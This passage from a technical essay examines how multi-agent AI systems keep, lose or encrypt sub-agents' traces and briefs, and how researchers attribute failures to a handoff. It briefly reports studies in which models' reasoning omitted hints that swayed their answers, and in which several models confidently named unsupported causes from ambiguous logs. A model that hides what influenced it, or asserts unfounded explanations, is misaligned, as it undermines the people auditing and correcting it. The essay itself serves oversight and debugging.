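Those comparisons show how much of the benefit an agent can get without delegating. The table gives scores on BrowseComp.

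| | One agent, no context management | One agent with context management | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Models with 30 billion parameters | 43.4 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

The first row uses one model, K2.5, throughout. With crude context management, where the harness discarded the accumulated history when the context became too long, the model achieved about four-fifths of the gain it achieved with a swarm. The second row is weaker evidence because it compares three separately trained models, Tongyi DeepResearch, MiroThinker-1.7-mini and SearchSwarm. The last two differ by only two or three questions out of 1,266.

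*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence from a single agent that used no sub-agents. The agent had to itemise expenses in an online form. It finished the job in 71.0% of cases with its full history, 79.0% with only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls and a short summary of its earlier progress.

If Lan and colleagues are right, Yan and Anthropic disagree less than their essays suggest. Yan's design for very long tasks included a model that condenses the history, so both sides accept that an agent will sometimes have to continue from a condensed history. They would still have to decide when to condense it, what to keep, and whether the agent can go back to the full one.

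But using the same model in both roles does not give the two contexts the same information, as GPT-5's mistaken brief about a song showed. Delegation has one advantage over compaction, which is that the orchestrator keeps its own history and can compare the sub-agent's report with it.

Sub-agents that are copies of one model are least like a single agent when they work in parallel, as SearchSwarm's do, because they can still make conflicting decisions. These conflicts rarely matter when each copy is looking up a different fact, but they can when the copies are changing the same code.

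## What record remains of a sub-agent's reasoning

Suppose the shop in the invented payment example finds that it has charged more customers twice, six weeks after the sub-agent fixed the failing test. A developer opens the payment module and sees that it can send a request three times without an identifier. That explains the fault, but the developer also wants to know why the sub-agent wrote the code that way. If the sub-agent never thought about duplicate payments, its other changes may have the same fault. If it believed that the payment provider filters out repeated requests, the developer needs to find out where that belief came from and whether other code relies on it.

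Once the sub-agent has finished, such reasons may be lost in three different ways, and opening its trace recovers them in only one of those cases.

### Unwritten, unreported and withheld reasons

An agent may never write down its reason for a choice, and the choice may first appear in a tool call. If the payment sub-agent's reasoning never mentions identifiers, the developer can't learn from the logs why it left one out. Implicit decisions usually go unexplained in this way. The developer could run the same model on the same task many times and count how often it leaves out the identifier, but that would measure the model's tendency and wouldn't explain this one choice.

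An agent may also write a reason in its trace and leave it out of its report. Suppose the sub-agent considered waiting longer for the provider's first answer, then rejected the idea because customers would be stuck at the checkout. Its 300-token report omits this reasoning, but anyone who opens the trace can read it.

Finally, someone may delete or withhold a reason that the agent did write down. The developer then finds either no file or encrypted text, and can recover the reason only if another copy exists or the company with the key agrees to decrypt it.

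The table shows what the developer could learn from each record in this example.

| Record | Does it show the repeated requests? | Does it explain why the sub-agent did not just wait longer? | Does it explain the missing identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed code | Yes | No | No |
| The sub-agent's report | No, only that the module copes with slow answers | No | No |
| The sub-agent's trace | Yes | Yes | No, but it shows that the question never came up |
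| The same trace after deletion | No | No | No |

The orchestrator's trace contains both the user's complaint about double charges and the brief that left it out, so the developer could also see that the sub-agent had no warning.

### Where Claude Code keeps the traces

Claude Code saves each sub-agent's trace on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, each sub-agent has a separate file, with its ID in the file name, in the folder for the session that started the sub-agent. Compacting the main conversation does not change these files, so a sub-agent's trace can still be complete when the orchestrator has only a summary of its own earlier work.

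Anthropic warns that the format of these files is internal and changes between versions, so a script that reads them directly may break with any release. A person who wants to read a conversation can use Claude Code's export command, which writes it out as plain text.

By default, Claude Code deletes sub-agent transcripts after 30 days, so the developer who investigates after six weeks would find none unless someone had changed the setting. Recent versions, however, keep transcripts from Anthropic's desktop app regardless of age, unless an organisation has set its own limit or certain health-privacy settings apply. Users can delete web sessions that run on Anthropic's servers at any time, and Anthropic states that this permanently removes the session's event data.

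A team can also have a script archive the transcript whenever a session ends. Sub-agents' transcripts are in separate files, so a script that copies only the main transcript would save the orchestrator's side of each handoff but not the sub-agent's.

Developers who build applications with Anthropic's Agent SDK can match each sub-agent's work to its instructions as messages arrive. Each message from a sub-agent includes a `parent_tool_use_id` field, which identifies the tool call that started that sub-agent and contains its brief. In the TypeScript version, messages also have an agent ID that stays the same if the sub-agent resumes later.

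### Questioning a finished sub-agent in Claude Code

Claude Code can resume a finished sub-agent with its full history, including its reasoning, so the orchestrator can question the sub-agent about its work. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, a sub-agent searches a codebase, finishes, and then answers a follow-up question that depends on what it found. In the payment example, the orchestrator could ask whether the sub-agent had considered any other fix, and the sub-agent could answer from its trace.

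Claude cannot resume the built-in sub-agents for exploring code and for planning, because they run only once and return no ID. This is a significant gap, since their findings may shape everything the orchestrator does next. A developer also has to resume the original session to reach any sub-agent in it, and resuming no longer works once Claude Code has deleted the transcript. Until version 2.1.304, a sub-agent that received a message right after finishing could forget its most recent work.

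Compaction can also remove reasons from a sub-agent's context, since sub-agents compact their contexts when these fill up. When Claude Code resumes a compacted main session, it loads only the latest summary and the messages that the summary did not replace. If sub-agents resume in the same way, a resumed sub-agent may no longer have a reason in its context even though the reason is still in the file. For a long task, the developer should therefore read the file as well as question the sub-agent.

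### Codex and OpenAI's programming interfaces

Codex also keeps local records, storing each conversation thread in its own file in folders arranged by date, as Vaughan describes in *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (2026). A folder for one day may therefore contain an orchestrator's thread and those of its sub-agents, but the folder structure doesn't show which started which. Shi, who studied Codex's source code, writes that Codex saves the link between parent and child separately. It can restore a child thread from its file, and archive or delete it together with its parent. A sub-agent's trace may therefore disappear when someone archives or deletes the main conversation.

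This storage is changing. Vaughan's *Paginated Thread History* (2026) reports that version 0.145.0, released in July 2026, introduced an experimental system for storing, searching and resuming threads. Users of the command-line version can also switch between the threads of running sub-agents and inspect each one, according to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation.

OpenAI also runs sub-agents on its own servers for developers who use its programming interfaces. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a version in which each agent's name shows its place in the hierarchy. For example, `/root/reviewer/tester` is a sub-agent of the reviewer, which is a sub-agent of the main agent. The main agent can give a finished sub-agent a follow-up task, and it can interrupt a sub-agent without deleting its context. It can also list all the agents, but the list includes only each agent's last task message, not its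 full history.

OpenAI's newer Agents API saves each sub-agent's history for developers to inspect. Every saved turn has a field that identifies the sub-agent responsible, or is empty if the main agent did the work. A developer who finds a suspicious command can look up its turn to see which agent ran it, but can find out why only if that agent's trace includes its reasons.

The live event stream is a less complete record. It records when the orchestrator creates, messages, waits for or interrupts a sub-agent, but these entries can omit the content of the messages, and the stream does not include a full transcript. A company that logs only the stream might know that the orchestrator started a sub-agent at 10:14 but have no copy of the brief.

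### When the provider withholds the text

Since June 2026, Codex has encrypted some of the briefs that orchestrators send to sub-agents. According to Vaughan's *Multi-Agent V2 Hides What Your Sub-Agents Were Told* (2026), the local record contains the encrypted brief, and the field for readable text is empty. OpenAI's servers decrypt the brief for the sub-agent, but the user can't read it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, required encrypted briefs, while the smallest, Luna, still used readable ones. GPT-5.5 required encryption for a time and then apparently went back to readable briefs. Some developers also reported handoffs that failed because the software could not decrypt the brief, so the sub-agent did not receive its instructions either.

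ignatremizov's bug report *Regression* calls this the removal of a readable audit trail. The request to OpenAI was modest: to store a readable copy on the user's computer next to the encrypted one. OpenAI had given no reason for the change when The Decoder reported on it. Users suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training models on the briefs. The Decoder thought privacy an equally plausible motive, because OpenAI already encrypts intermediate results so that it can pass them between requests without keeping readable text on its servers. The reference for the Agents API also allows for both forms. OpenAI defines the content that agents exchange as either plain or encrypted text.

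In the payment example, the developer could still read the commands the sub-agent ran and the code it changed. But with an encrypted brief, the developer could not check whether the orchestrator had mentioned the double charges. A sub-agent that ignored a warning and one that never received it might leave very similar local records.

Providers withhold reasoning more widely than briefs. OpenAI and Anthropic may both return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, or return the reasoning encrypted for the software to send back with the next request. A harness can save only what it receives, so a person may not be able to read all of a sub-agent's reasoning, even if the sub-agent is documented as keeping it when resumed.

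This also limits what a developer can conclude when something is missing from the trace. In the table above, the trace showed that the sub-agent had never raised the question of an identifier, but that holds only if the trace contains all the reasoning. If the developer has only a summary, the sub-agent may have considered an identifier in a sentence that the summary left out. The reason would then seem never to have been written, when in fact it was withheld.

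### Why an agent's later explanation is weak evidence

A user who finds the duplicate charges will probably ask the orchestrator first, since they have been talking to it. It might answer that the sub-agent repeated the request because the provider was slow. The orchestrator has never read the sub-agent's reasoning, so it is inferring a likely reason from the report and perhaps from the changed code, even though its answer sounds like a firsthand account.

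As with compaction, different histories can lead to the same text. A sub-agent that rejected a longer wait and one that never considered it might return the same report. If the orchestrator looks only at that report, it is equally likely to give any particular explanation in both cases. The explanation may be right, because a capable model can often guess why someone would write a given piece of code, but the orchestrator's confidence doesn't show which history occurred.

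The user may see even less than the main agent does. Anthropic notes that the main agent may summarise a sub-agent's report in its own answer, and that developers who want the exact wording have to ask for it.

Questioning the sub-agent is better because its context contains the trace. If it wrote that a longer wait would hold up the checkout, it can repeat this, and the developer can check the answer against the file. But the trace doesn't explain the missing identifier. If asked about it, the resumed sub-agent will probably still give a reason, for example that it assumed the provider would recognise duplicates. That would be a new explanation, written after the event by a model whose context now includes the question. The developer should therefore also ask for the passage in the trace that supports the answer.

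Even reasoning written before a choice may leave out what influenced that choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

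Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The questions were short, and a model could use the hints in them without writing out its reasoning. When a sub-agent rules out expired credentials by trying them, its trace contains the test and the result, so a reader does not have to rely on the agent's account. The measurement matters most for choices with no such evidence, like the decision not to wait longer. The sub-agent's sentence about customers at the checkout may not give its full reason for repeating the request.

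### OpenTelemetry's record of events

Companies that run many agents, often from several suppliers, need records in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, provides one. It breaks a job into timed operations called spans, each of which includes the identifier of the span that started it. The spans form a tree called a trace, which is different from an agent's full trace of reasoning and tool calls.

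OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the spans that record agent runs, model calls and tool calls, along with details such as the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens. If the harness passes the trace identifiers to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's run appears as a branch under the orchestrator's. A developer can then see which agent started which, in what order, how long each took and where an error occurred.

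The software records the text of messages only if developers turn this on, because prompts and answers can be very long and may contain personal data. The format also has a place for a model's reasoning, but the software can record the reasoning only if the provider returns it.

With text recording turned off, the payment example would leave a diagram showing a sub-agent under the orchestrator, a series of model calls and tool uses, and a successful finish. The diagram would omit the brief, the content of the edit and the three explanations the sub-agent considered. Turning recording on could preserve all of these in a second place, unaffected by Claude Code's 30-day deletion. They would last as long as the company keeps its logs, though no standard can record reasons the agent never wrote down.

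OpenAI writes that it also preserves logs from its own use of Codex so that it can "understand and audit what the agent did".

### Agent Trace and links from code to conversations

An investigation often starts with a line of code, long after the session that produced it. Git, the version control software most developers use, can show who changed the line, when, and any explanation the person or agent wrote at the time. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) presents an open specification for linking a change to the conversation behind it. The specification's other supporters when it was announced in January 2026 included Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules and Amp.

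An Agent Trace record links a range of lines of code to a conversation and notes whether a person or an AI wrote them. The conversation stays where the agent's maker stores it, and the record contains its address. Cognition's reasons for this are that conversations can be long and contain images, pasted prompts would make a codebase hard to read, and storing the text separately keeps personal information out of the shared record.

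Cognition says it wants to preserve why something happened as well as what happened. The specification does this only indirectly, because the record holds a link to the reasons rather than the reasons themselves. If the link leads to a transcript that Claude Code deleted after 30 days, the developer learns only that an explanation may have existed. The link also has to lead to the right conversation. In the payment example, the developer would need a link to the sub-agent's conversation to find the sentence about waiting longer, since a link to the main conversation would lead to the same 300-token report.

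Cognition expects agents to benefit too, because an agent that can look up the history of a piece of code should waste less time repeating old mistakes. As evidence, it cites reports that models such as GPT-5 scored up to three points higher on a coding benchmark when given their own earlier reasoning and tool calls. Those models were continuing their own work, however, and Cognition had not yet measured the benefit to an agent that reads another agent's conversation months later.

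### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but not full traces. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, compared with Claude Code's default of 30 days. Article 12 does not mention sub-agents or reasoning. A high-risk system would presumably have to log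 its sub-agents' actions when they were relevant to risks, modifications or monitoring, but a company could probably comply without keeping the sub-agents' reasons. The requirement would usually not apply to an ordinary coding agent, like the one in the payment example.

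## Can a failure be traced to the handoff that caused it?

Even with every trace saved, a developer still has to work out which agent made the mistake and at which step. In the payment example, that could mean searching 45,000 tokens from the orchestrator and 60,000 from the sub-agent. Researchers began to study this problem in 2025, at first by sorting failures into types.

### What the MAST catalogue counted

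MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues published in March 2025. Six human experts developed the categories while reading traces from seven multi-agent systems. For a later version, the researchers had a language model apply the categories to more traces, bringing the annotated total to more than 1,600. The shares in this table come from the earlier version, which had just over 200 traces, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them.

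| Category | Kinds of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% |
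| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | 21.3% |

In the later version, misalignment accounts for about 32%. Neither figure is the share of failures caused by lost information. Only two of the 14 kinds of failure, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, directly describe such a loss, and together they made up less than 3% of failures in both versions.

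That small share probably doesn't apply to isolated sub-agents. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, which leaves an agent less to withhold. In the tests with business documents, sub-agents worked in separate contexts, and their reports left out at least one of two contradictory figures about two-thirds of the time. An annotator can also miss an omission if the log doesn't show what the agent had read.

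*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* adds that three of MAST's kinds of failure (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise when each agent has its own context. That may be true of the agents it studies, which work for different people, but it is too strong for orchestrators and sub-agents. Compaction can lose history, and the orchestrators that Stojanovska and colleagues tested often sent out the same task twice.

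MAST is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have long overtaken the ones its systems ran on. It also counts the mistakes in a run without showing which one ruined the result. For example, an agent may harmlessly repeat a step and then misread a number that decides the answer. Later researchers therefore tried to identify the mistake that caused the failure.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

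The Who&When benchmark of 2025 scores models on how well they trace a failure to its source. It contains 184 failed runs, and human annotators marked one agent and one step in each as responsible. A model reads the log and has to name both.

The step to find is the decisive error. Let $\tau$ be a failed run, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run after someone corrects step $t$ and lets the agents continue from there. If $\Omega$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the decisive error is

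$$t^* = \min\{t : \Omega(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\}$$

In words, it is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

In the original tests, the best method for naming the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Results had improved a great deal by October 2026, when *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported some of the highest scores so far. The method cuts a long log into segments and has a model read each one in full, alongside summaries of the others. The model records which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces each of these back to its source and forward to its effects. Finally, it compares the candidates and chooses one.

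In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave a total of five instead of six. The agent at step 16 had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, so the method attributed the error to step 16 and not to the agent that fetched the table.

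The next table compares this method with giving a model the whole log and asking it to find the error. Both used GLM-5.2. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, agent | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, the older benchmark, most of the improvement in finding the step that caused the failure came from the method rather than the model. A 2026 model that read the whole log at once scored 17.9%, only slightly above the 14.2% in the original tests. It came within three steps of the right one 68.5% of the time, but many of the runs have only about ten steps, which makes this easier.

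The same simple method scored almost four times as high on Who&When Pro, which suggests that the benchmark poses an easier problem. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known with unusual certainty. But an inserted error may stand out from the steps around it more than an agent's own mistake would, so the scores on the older benchmark are probably the better guide to real debugging.

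Even when Deng and colleagues' method finds the right step, it often can't classify the mistake. It named the correct kind of error in at most 41% of the runs from Who&When Pro. Its diagnoses still helped when the researchers fed them into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback.

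### A correct report and a faulty brief

In another invented example, a user asks how many people a company employs in Dublin. The orchestrator's brief reads: "Find out how many people the company employs in Ireland. Use its latest annual report." The sub-agent finds in the report that the company has 4,200 employees in Ireland, with 2,900 in Dublin and 1,300 in Cork. It reports that the company employs 4,200 people in Ireland and cites the page. The orchestrator then tells the user that 4,200 people work in Dublin.

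| Record | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| The final answer, next to the true figure | The answer is wrong |
| The sub-agent's report, next to the page it cites | The report is correct |
| The sub-agent's trace | It followed the brief, and it read the Dublin figure without reporting it |
| The brief, next to the user's question | The orchestrator asked about Ireland instead of Dublin |
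| The orchestrator's reasoning | Perhaps why, for instance because it assumed that all the Irish staff worked in Dublin |

The investigator can find the fault only by comparing the brief with the user's question, both of which are in the orchestrator's trace. The sub-agent's trace alone would show a correct answer to the question in the brief. The case resembles GPT-5's brief, which was about a song but should have been about a novel. If the brief were encrypted, as some of Codex's are, the investigator might not be able to tell whether the orchestrator had asked about Ireland or the sub-agent had widened the question on its own.

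If the brief had been right and the report wrong, the investigator would need the sub-agent's trace to find out whether it had misread the page, opened an old one or been blocked from the site.

Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the brief, because a brief about Dublin would have led to the right answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. The report contained the word "Ireland", so an orchestrator whose job included checking reports could still have noticed the mismatch. In that case, the decisive error under the second rule would be the final answer.

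Under both rules, the failure is the orchestrator's, but the step differs. This is one reason scores for naming the agent are much higher than scores for naming the step. Another is that a run has fewer agents than steps.

People disagree about steps too. Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failed runs independently before discussing them. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several models as judges of failed runs and found that they can disagree even when they receive identical inputs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows for several responsible steps in one run, and asks models to explain each and say what the agent should have done instead. If a model scores 52.7% against a single official answer,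 some of the diagnoses marked wrong may be reasonable.

An investigator can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and running the agents again from there. When Chen and colleagues gave an automated investigator this ability, its accuracy in naming the step that caused the failure rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A single successful rerun proves little because agents behave differently from run to run, so in the Dublin example the investigator would have to rerun both the old brief and the corrected one several times.

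### Checking one handoff at a time

The Dublin diagnosis came from comparing what went into a handoff with what came out. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) automates a similar comparison. A model first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. For the most likely pairs, it judges whether the later step used the earlier one faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. It then rereads the whole log with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which may be one that the checks did not flag.

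In one case, a program correctly computed that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A map of which step relied on which would connect the program's output, the next agent's reading and the final answer, but it wouldn't show where the error began.

Guo and colleagues' experiments on four sets of runs support that distinction. Knowing which steps relied on which gave mixed results, but adding the judgements about each handoff raised accuracy in naming the step that caused the failure by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On three of the four sets, checking only selected handoffs worked at least as well as checking every pair of steps, with 13% to 23% as many checks.

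Guo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean not only briefs and reports but also tool results that an agent reads, so their gains don't show how well the method would find faults in briefs alone.

### How much depends on the record

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read before writing. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from such a log. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, with complete records, and then removed parts of those records. Their automated investigator could look up entries in the record and had the correct answer to the original task.

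| What the investigator could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, the agents and the system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent had read | 56% | 19% |
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the increase from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the investigator found the right step in about one more case in eight when it had complete records, and still missed it in seven cases out of ten.

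No published experiment appears to compare complete sub-agent traces with briefs and reports alone. TraceElephant comes closest, but even its least complete record includes everything the sub-agents wrote along the way, which an orchestrator under context isolation never receives. A direct test would have two investigators examine the same failed runs. One would see only the orchestrator's trace, including its briefs and the reports it received, while the other would also see the sub-agents' traces. The second investigator's advantage would presumably be small for faults like the one in the Dublin brief and large for faults inside a sub-agent's search.

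Researchers do not always use complete records when they have them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) drew runs from TraceElephant but discarded the record of what each agent had read, so that the runs would match Who&When's format. *RecordRoute* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in what an investigator can observe, which makes their scores hard to compare.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed information more systematically. They generated runs in which a component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, such as the wrong customer's ticket. Later components applied the update correctly to that record, and a final check failed. They tested five models on detecting whether something had gone wrong and locating where it began.

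When the models could see everything, they found the exact origin in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. When they saw only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they still detected almost every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5%. Nearly all their answers pointed to the update, where the damage became visible. A company that leaves text recording off may therefore learn that an agent failed but have almost no chance of learning where the mistake began.

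Removing only the content of the decisions reduced accuracy to zero for every model. This is partly because of how Zhu and Pu built the test. The faults came in pairs with different origins, and without the decisions the two records in a pair were identical, so even a perfect reader could only guess.

A careful investigator would say that an ambiguous record doesn't identify the cause. When the ambiguous records were otherwise detailed, Claude Opus 5 named a cause anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. When Zhu and Pu told the models to rule out rival explanations before answering, the first three rates fell to zero, 13.9% and 38.9%, but the other two models still always named a cause. No model gave an unsupported answer when the records were very sparse, so the surrounding detail seems to lead models to a false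 diagnosis.

The 97% score comes from short, artificial workflows. On real failures from TraceElephant, the same five models found the decisive step only 10% to 24% of the time, though Zhu and Pu had shortened the longer entries. With the content removed, the models never found the decisive step.

Anthropic had a similar experience with its Research system. Users reported that agents were missing obvious information, and the developers could not see why. The agents might have written bad search queries, chosen poor sources or run into failing tools. All three problems occur during a search, and a short report could look the same in each case. After Anthropic added full tracing, its developers could diagnose such failures and fix them systematically. Anthropic doesn't say how many failures it diagnosed this way, or how much the sub-agents' traces helped compared with the orchestrator's.

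### One long trace or several short ones

Yan's single-threaded agent leaves one continuous record, while an orchestrator and its sub-agents leave several. TraceElephant offers the only direct comparison of how useful these records are for tracing failures, and it is a rough one. One of its three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent with separate parts for tasks such as planning and editing code. With complete records, the investigator found the right step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. SWE-Agent contributed only 44 failed runs, all software repairs, so the comparison shows only that a single agent's failures were not noticeably easier to explain.

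A continuous trace keeps the user's request, the decision and its consequences in one place and in order. In the Dublin example, a single agent could have made the same mistake in a search query, but the investigator would find the query and the question in one file.

The step that caused a failure can be hard to find. The failed software repairs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 119.7 steps, and the evidence needed to recognise an error was often spread over much earlier steps. Early mistakes are even harder to find when their effects take time to appear. In Magentic-One, one of the multi-agent systems in TraceElephant, most decisive errors occurred in the first third of a run. Chen and colleagues' investigator found only 8% of those, compared with 52% of the decisive errors in the last third. Many of these early errors were planning mistakes by the orchestrator. A faulty brief is the same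 kind of mistake, so it may be among the hardest to trace by reading a log from end to end.

Compaction further complicates a continuous trace. The full history may still be on disk, but the agent acted on a summary of it. Even if the user's complaint about double charges appears on the first page of the file, the agent may not have had it in its context when it changed the payment code. To find out, the investigator needs the summary or has to work out what it contained. Chen and colleagues measured this gap when they hid what each agent had read.

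Separate traces make that question easier to answer, because a sub-agent's context begins with its brief and contains little else from outside. Each trace is also shorter, and Deng and colleagues found that dividing a long log into segments improved their method's accuracy. They started with a complete log, though, whereas with sub-agents someone has to keep every trace and record which brief started it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes how hard it is to attribute a failure when logs preserve the surface messages but not how information passed between agents.

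Better tools can make a long log easier to search. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has one agent turn a log into a map that merges routine steps and links steps that influenced each other. A second agent explores the map and checks it against the log. On the part of Who&When with automatically assembled teams, this raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same model. Missing records are a more serious weakness than length, because no tool can search a trace that a company has deleted.

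Conflicts between parallel sub-agents are the hardest case for separate traces. In the invented shop, where the payment module and the order page both repeat requests, each sub-agent's trace shows a reasonable repair. Correcting either change alone would still leave duplicate requests, so neither step is a decisive error by the Who&When definition. The only single correction that would have helped is for the orchestrator to warn both sub-agents about the double charges. An investigator would have to read all three traces together to notice that this warning was missing.
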